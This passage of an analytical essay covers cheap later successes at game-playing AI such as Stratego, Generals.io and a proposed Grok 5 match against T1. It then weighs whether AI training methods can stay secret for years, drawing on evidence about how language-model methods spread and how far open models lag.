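The same techniques worked in other games. In Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces per player, Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against three of the world's top four players. Niemeijer lost his first series narrowly, 21–26 with three draws, to a version without search. He played again once the search was ready and lost 14–31 with five draws, although he now knew the program's habits. The researchers also set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best earlier programs at dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third.

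### Effort, methods or cheaper chips?

Ataraxos cost about 500 times less to train than DeepNash and learned from 100 to 200 times fewer examples. If each example had cost the same, using fewer of them would have cut the bill by a factor of 100 to 200. The remaining factor of roughly 2.5 to 5 came from everything that made each example cheaper, including newer chips and a much faster simulation of the game.

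Better methods therefore explain most of the saving. This calculation could understate the role of the chips, because the two programs' networks may have needed different amounts of computing per example, or that of the methods, because Ataraxos became much stronger than DeepNash with less data.

Some of those methods did not exist when DeepMind trained DeepNash. Sokota and colleagues published the idea behind their regularisation in 2023 and the idea behind their search in 2024, and they credit the selective training to a 2025 paper on self-driving. A team that tried Stratego in 2022 with the methods of the time might well have failed too, so the game was probably hard then mainly because researchers lacked ideas rather than money.

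The ideas were public, but applying them to Stratego still took new work. The researchers wrote a simulator that runs entirely on graphics processors and handles the game's complicated rules against endless chasing. The $8,000 leaves out this work, the failed experiments and the years of research on the methods. Like the $144 for Pluribus, it covers only the final run.

In Stratego, the cheap later success followed a serious attempt that had failed, and it relied on methods that the first team lacked. A cheap later success therefore does not always mean that a task was merely neglected.

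### Could the same approach work in the three original games?

The Generals.io agent has a lot in common with Ataraxos. A small group trained it for seven days on four GPUs, with a simulator that runs at more than 40 million frames per second on a single GPU. They trained only on the most informative moves, which halved the computation in each round. According to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, they dropped three techniques from earlier approaches: imitating human players, giving extra rewards during the game, and training against a population of different opponents. AlphaStar had relied on imitation and a population of opponents, and OpenAI Five on extra rewards.

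The Generals.io and Stratego programs both depended on simulators that their developers could write themselves, so their results do not show that a few GPUs could now match AlphaStar. Those games have simple enough rules for this, but StarCraft II and Dota 2 are large commercial programs, and a more efficient learning algorithm would not make them run faster. It could reduce the number of games needed, but nobody has shown by how much.

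Six-player poker, by contrast, is easy to simulate, but Sokota and colleagues tested their methods only on games with no more than two opposing sides. Dou dizhu has three players, but two of them win or lose together. Whether the methods would work against five independent opponents is an open question, and testing this would take little work because the code for Stratego, Hanabi and dou dizhu is public.

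### Grok 5 and T1

The most prominent plan to return to this kind of game involves League of Legends, a five-against-five game similar to Dota 2. On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, the next language model from his company xAI, should play the best human team in 2026. The reigning world champions, the Korean team T1, replied, "We are ready. Are you?" Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, offered to discuss it.

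GameRevolution quotes two conditions that Musk set. Grok 5 would see the game only through a camera pointed at the monitor, with vision no better than 20/20, and it would react and click no faster than a human. According to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), it would have to learn the game by reading and experimenting.

These conditions are stricter than those for OpenAI Five, which read its information directly from the game, while Grok 5 would have to recognise everything on a screen. But the speed limit is vague. Sheep Esports describes it as average human ability, while IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* compares it to the speed of a professional player, which is much faster than average. AlphaStar's games also showed that a program can gain an advantage under such a limit by wasting fewer clicks.

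T1's star, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said on Korean television that the two sides would agree to limit the program's reaction speed, because the match would be pointless if the program dodged every attack instantly, as NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話* reports. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, warned on the same programme that the match would be extremely dangerous for Faker without such a limit. Other important rules remain unclear, such as how many of the game's characters would be available and whether xAI could train a special version of Grok for the match.

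IBTimes Australia reported that the match still had no date in April 2026. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) had reported that Grok 5 was expected in the first quarter of 2026, but on 10 November Musk still described it as a future model. He expected it to surpass a rival model within "2 or 3 months", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). The match had therefore apparently not taken place by then, and it looked unlikely to happen before the end of 2026.

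The challenge shows that a rich company can still see value in a game of this kind. IBTimes Australia says that Musk presented it as a test of progress towards general intelligence and invited people to join xAI to work on it. A win would be the first of its kind, so it would bring much more publicity than a second win at Dota 2. But an announced match adds nothing to exposure until a team works on it. If Grok 5 played and lost, that would be only weak evidence that League of Legends is too hard for AI, because a specialised system with direct access to the game might have won.

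### Language models at StarCraft II and poker

Recent projects have returned to StarCraft II with language models, which learn mostly from text. They test how well this general knowledge helps a model play a game for which it has had little or no special training. That is a different ability from AlphaStar's, which came from playing an enormous number of games.

In *Compiled Agency*, language models wrote the programs that played, so the programs' near-perfect record against the built-in bots is mainly evidence of programming skill. In *JEV-Star*, a language model makes the plans, which is closer to playing. SenseTime's DI-star agents would be a harder test for both projects than the bots. An evening of Zerg-against-Zerg games with them would show how far a language model is from a specialised agent that has learned by practice.

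Poker programs such as SpinGPT and PokerGPT also start from language models. A language model could be useful at the table without playing as well as Pluribus, for example by explaining its decisions or noticing an opponent's habits from a description. Agreeing with a solver on typical hands would not be enough to match Pluribus.

### Why a few successes prove little

The work on Stratego and Generals.io succeeded, as did Rerun and Tencent's work on Honor of Kings. In all four cases, researchers trained a strong program in two months or less, and three of the four projects needed far less hardware than AlphaStar or OpenAI Five. These successes don't show that every neglected game would be as easy to master.

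If ten teams returned to old games and only two succeeded, those two might publish their results while the other eight moved on without announcing it. Every return in the literature would then be a success, although the true success rate was 20%. Teams also choose games that suit their methods. Sokota and colleagues had spent years on games with hidden information before they published Ataraxos, and Tencent owned the game it worked on.

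A fairer test would start with a list of all games in which a program achieved a famous result, or failed to, by some fixed date. Researchers could then follow each game for several years and record who returned to it, how much they spent and how far they got. The list would keep the games that nobody returned to and the projects that failed, though finding the failed projects would mean asking the teams directly.

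## Do these cases show that AI methods can stay secret for years?

The three game results are poor evidence that AI methods can stay secret for years. Each team described its method in a paper in the year of its success, and hardly anyone then tried to match the result. When rivals badly wanted a result, as with several language models, they usually caught up or came close within a year.

Someone who wanted to argue from the games to long-lasting secrets would need four premises:

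1. The results went unmatched for years.
2. Rivals could not match them.
3. What the rivals lacked was knowledge.
4. The same holds for the methods of today's leading laboratories.

A reader might infer from seven years without a rival that AI methods can stay secret for years. That inference depends on all four premises, and only the claim that the results went unmatched holds up well.

### The results went unmatched, but the methods spread

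No known outside team has matched any of the three results, although ROA-Star might have matched AlphaStar and a private poker bot might have matched Pluribus. This doesn't show that the methods stayed secret, because a method can reach people able to use it before anyone matches the original system's playing strength. By 2021, three companies had trained StarCraft II agents with AlphaStar's combination of imitation and reinforcement learning, and Tencent had extended OpenAI's method to more than twice as many heroes in Honor of Kings.

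### Rivals mostly did not try

Rivals' exposure at the full games was close to zero, and without effort a result stays unmatched whether its method is secret or public.

StarCraft II is a rough test of whether a lack of know-how held rivals back, because the know-how became easier to get over time. Tencent published its code and trained agent in 2020, SenseTime released its own from 2021, and DeepMind released part of AlphaStar's code in 2023. If that had been the obstacle, some rivals should have gone further after these releases, but no known project did, except perhaps ROA-Star.

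The test is imperfect because none of the releases included a working league for all three races, and researchers were leaving for language models at about the same time. Still, the lack of progress fits a shortage of money or interest better than a shortage of knowledge.

### What the teams published and what they kept

| | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five | Pluribus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Paper on the imitation stage, the learning algorithm and the league | Paper on the training system, with the rewards and Rerun's settings | Paper with pseudocode for the training and for the order of steps in the search |
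| Code | Kept in 2019, partly released in 2023 without the league | Kept | Kept |
| Trained system | Kept | Kept, apart from four days of public games | Kept |
| What outsiders could study | Recordings of the ladder games | Public matches | Hands from the experiments |

Rivals could read how each system worked, but they had to write the software themselves. They also lacked the practical knowledge that the teams had picked up while building the systems and hadn't written down.

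In StarCraft II, Tencent took about a year to get its smaller league working for one race pairing, so whatever DeepMind left out of its paper delayed a capable team by about that long.

In Dota 2, much of the know-how was about running a very large training system. OpenAI published many of its lessons, and Tencent built its own system for Honor of Kings.

Of the three projects, Pluribus is the most likely to have kept something important secret, because its pseudocode leaves out the main calculation in the search. The missing code probably slowed rivals down, but other groups have since written two-player programs with a similar search, so there is no sign that the code contained an idea they could not find themselves.

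A laboratory can also lose its own know-how, as DeepMind found when DeepNash's code stopped working. A company that keeps a method secret therefore has to maintain it too.

These seven years also don't show that an unpublished method would stay unmatched for even longer. Most rivals weren't trying to catch up, so publishing the methods helped few competitors.

### When rivals wanted the result

Language models are a better test because a stronger one can bring in users and money. OpenAI published GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020. Ben Cottier's series for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, finished in late 2022, covers how similar models spread. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta took 23 months to publish OPT-175B, a deliberate copy whose accuracy was about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks. EleutherAI,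 an independent research group, also tried to copy GPT-3 but had not succeeded when Cottier wrote.

Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on computing for GPT-3's final training run, and $49 million including earlier experiments. The final run cost nearly four times the $3.2 million estimated for AlphaStar's, so several companies could have afforded to repeat AlphaStar, but they had less reason to.

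Lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle either. Cottier ranks computing power as the largest obstacle and engineering talent as the second, and says most of the technical insights were public. He estimates that knowing all of GPT-3's training settings would have saved about 8% of the computing cost. His best guess is that the lack of open training code delayed Meta by two weeks and EleutherAI by two months. Withheld code may have delayed AlphaStar's and OpenAI Five's rivals longer, because those systems had to run a game as well as train a network, but these figures suggest a delay of months rather than years.

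Before GPT-3, Google and DeepMind had the staff, data and processors to build a similar model, but Cottier thinks they did not realise how useful it would be, or how predictably models improve with size, until GPT-3 succeeded. He estimates that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its work on how models improve with scale, someone else would have made one of these discoveries after about six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

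The case also shows that publication dates are an unreliable measure of a lead. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but did not describe it until December 2021. DeepMind took seven months to overtake GPT-3, but anyone going by the paper would have thought it took 19.

Cottier's numbers are rough, and he warns that many rest on intuition. The developers of all nine models he studied also published training details. GPT-3 is therefore good evidence of how fast a method spreads when it is mostly public and others want it, but weaker evidence about methods that a company keeps secret.

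### When the details were secret

Two later examples are closer to real secrets. One is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an article by Anson Ho in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing the program within seven months of DeepMind revealing it. The team knew the general design but not the exact architecture or the training methods. DeepMind published those only on the day the academics presented their own program, RoseTTAFold.

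RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, though. It scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2, according to Epoch AI, which also estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute. By the strict definition for games, this would be a near miss. The comparison doesn't show whether the academics lacked some of DeepMind's know-how or some of its computing power.

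The other example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI announced it in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. Several other laboratories followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and gives a speculative figure ten times as high for o1.

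As Ho points out, OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make its lead longer than these four months. But he has also heard that Anthropic rebuilt the method within about two weeks of the announcement. If this hearsay is right, the best rivals can move faster than the public dates suggest.

Models with the same benchmark scores may not be equally useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and that only the models of summer 2026, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the same coding tasks as Anthropic's models. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but the four-month figure describes benchmark results better than practical use.

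Releasing a product reveals part of the idea behind it, which gives rivals an advantage that AlphaStar's rivals lacked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. But a subtle training trick may not be detectable in the finished system.

### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI compares models with a single index that combines many benchmarks. Its researchers used the index to estimate how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they found the strongest open model available, then the most recent date on which the best model of the time was not clearly better than it. They counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores.

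This is a generous test. If the open model has to have a higher score outright, the average lag rises from four months to six. Epoch AI's other estimates are similar:

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Open models at furniture-assembly puzzles, September 2026 | About 7 months |
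| Open models at cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The figures for furniture and cyber tasks come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the figure for Chinese models comes from a separate Epoch AI analysis.

The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest, although some of the difference may come from the services that host the open models for testing. Interconnects AI, a newsletter, notes that these comparisons use simple standard set-ups instead of the coding tools that developers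 train their models to use.

Doubling four months gives eight, and doubling the stricter estimate gives a year, so even after these corrections the gap is far shorter than seven years. But the figures measure how soon rivals match the leader's performance, which they can do without learning the leader's methods.

### How much is company know-how worth?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure the advantage that belongs to particular companies. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. They then fitted the equation

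ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

where y is the model's score after a correction for guessing and c is its training compute. The term δ depends on when the model came out and captures progress that all developers share. The term ν depends on the developer, and is what the researchers call secret sauce. Whatever remains, ε, is specific to the model.

The equation can express know-how as extra compute. The estimate of β is 0.789, and the estimate of ν is 1.407 higher for Microsoft than for small developers. Dividing 1.407 by 0.789 gives 1.78, and 10^1.78 is about 60, so a small developer would need about 60 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same score. The factor for DeepSeek is only 2.3.

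Across all 809 models, training compute explains 32% of the differences in performance, the company explains 14%, and shared progress explains about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to each model. In narrower groups of models, the company's share reaches 34%, though the paper's introduction gives a range of only 14–18%.

Company know-how mattered much less in the strongest models than in small, efficient ones. Mertens and colleagues compare Meta's Llama 2, the best model in their first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in their last. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between the two, enough by itself to account for the whole improvement. The difference in company know-how was equivalent to a little more than a doubling of compute. For small, efficient models, the compute that the main developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, with about half of the gain coming from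 company know-how and half from shared progress.

This is good evidence against the idea that secret methods alone keep the leaders ahead, but it has three weaknesses.

- The researchers left out reasoning models, because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. Reasoning was one of the largest changes of method in the period.
- The estimates are least certain for the companies that matter most here. OpenAI's models look about ten times as efficient as those of small developers, but one standard error either way gives a range from about 1.4 to 79 times. For OpenAI's largest models, the compute figures are themselves estimates.
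- Company know-how is not the same as secrecy. It includes good data and skilled engineers, as well as the use of a larger model to teach a smaller one. Some of it may be public and still hard to copy.

Models from the same company also varied widely in efficiency. After allowing for compute, date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of this variation comes from deliberate choices, such as specialising a model, but it suggests that much of a model's efficiency does not come from a fixed method that a company could keep secret.

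### Why some methods might give a longer lead

A method that works only with a lot of computing power is hard for outsiders to discover or check. Someone who tries it on a small machine may see no benefit and give up. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique. Researchers first tested it in 2019, mainly on small models that did not need the saving, and it became important only when models grew.

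Josephson and his colleagues also trained a small language model with three techniques that work at any size, which together gave the same benefit as about 3.5 times more compute. From the published literature, he estimates that techniques that need large scale can match a compute increase of 10 to 50 times or more, and have produced perhaps 99% of all the gains so far. These estimates are much less certain than the small-model result, because his team could not train large models to test them.

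AlphaStar's league looks like such a method, since Tencent's much smaller copy of it failed.

Tom Davidson, an AI forecasting researcher, objects that developers can learn a lot from small experiments and extrapolate. Josephson replies that experiments which leading laboratories call small may use hundreds of advanced chips. A method that depends on scale could therefore stay out of reach of universities and small companies for years, but it would be less protected from a rival laboratory with similar hardware.

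How long an advantage lasts also depends on its size. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by about a factor of three each year. If public methods keep improving at that rate, rivals who never discover a company's secret will still reach its present efficiency after ln(M)/ln(3) years, where M is the factor by which the secret cuts the compute. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described typical improvements of three sizes, which Josephson quotes:

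| Saving in compute | Time for public progress to catch up |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 months |
| 2 times | 8 months |
| 10 times | 25 months |

Independent discovery would shorten these times. But the company that holds the secret can also use public progress, so it may stay ahead for longer. The calculation agrees with the range of shelf lives that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give, from weeks to possibly years, though they have no measured case of a secret lasting years.

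They also explain why a stolen method can be worth more than a stolen model. A model gives a thief one working system, but a method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Their example is training language models on human feedback. A rival that had obtained this technique before publication could have made all its later models more useful. A stolen method only helps someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it, and honest competitors face the same limits.

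### The case for guarding methods

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for guarding such methods. He argued that the leading American laboratories treated security as an afterthought and were practically handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. He also expected AI systems to start doing AI research and make a decade of progress in methods in a year or less. If that happened, a lead of a few months could matter far more than it does today.

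Aschenbrenner forecast that the laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period ended in June 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right, because a successful thief has no reason to announce the theft. Theft could explain why Chinese models lag only a short time behind American ones, but so could independent discovery, published research or copying American models' answers.

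His argument does not support inferring from these games that AI methods can stay secret for years. He thinks that secrets are valuable and that laboratories are bad at keeping them, so he would expect a method to stay secret that long only with much better security. The three games don't test this, because the teams published their methods and left little worth stealing.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an insight could leak, and warn that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some insights. Protection against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, strict vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. The paper leaves each organisation to decide which insights deserve such protection, and it would make little sense for a method that competitors are likely to find within months.

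### The games do not show that secrets are short-lived either

The games also don't show that secret methods soon become known. Tencent's rebuilds show how quickly a capable team can use a published method, since its researchers started from DeepMind's and OpenAI's papers. The later success at Stratego also relied on public ideas. None of these projects had to discover a method that its inventors had hidden.

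The evidence from language models also leaves out methods that are still secret. We can date GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and o1 because their developers announced them. If a company has used an unannounced training trick for three years and nobody else has found it, it will not appear in any list of examples, so the known cases will tend to be those that came out quickly.

A short lag between models doesn't rule out such a trick either, because a rival can make up for not having it by using other methods or by training on the leader's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) this way, and that the practice could cut the compute a rival needs several-fold. The rival's model gets better, but its developers don't necessarily learn how Anthropic trained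 Claude.

We therefore can't infer how long methods stay secret from the lag of three to four months that Epoch AI has measured since 2023 alone. We would see that lag if the leaders kept finding new methods and lost each one after a few months, or if some methods had stayed secret throughout but rivals could make up the advantage in other ways.
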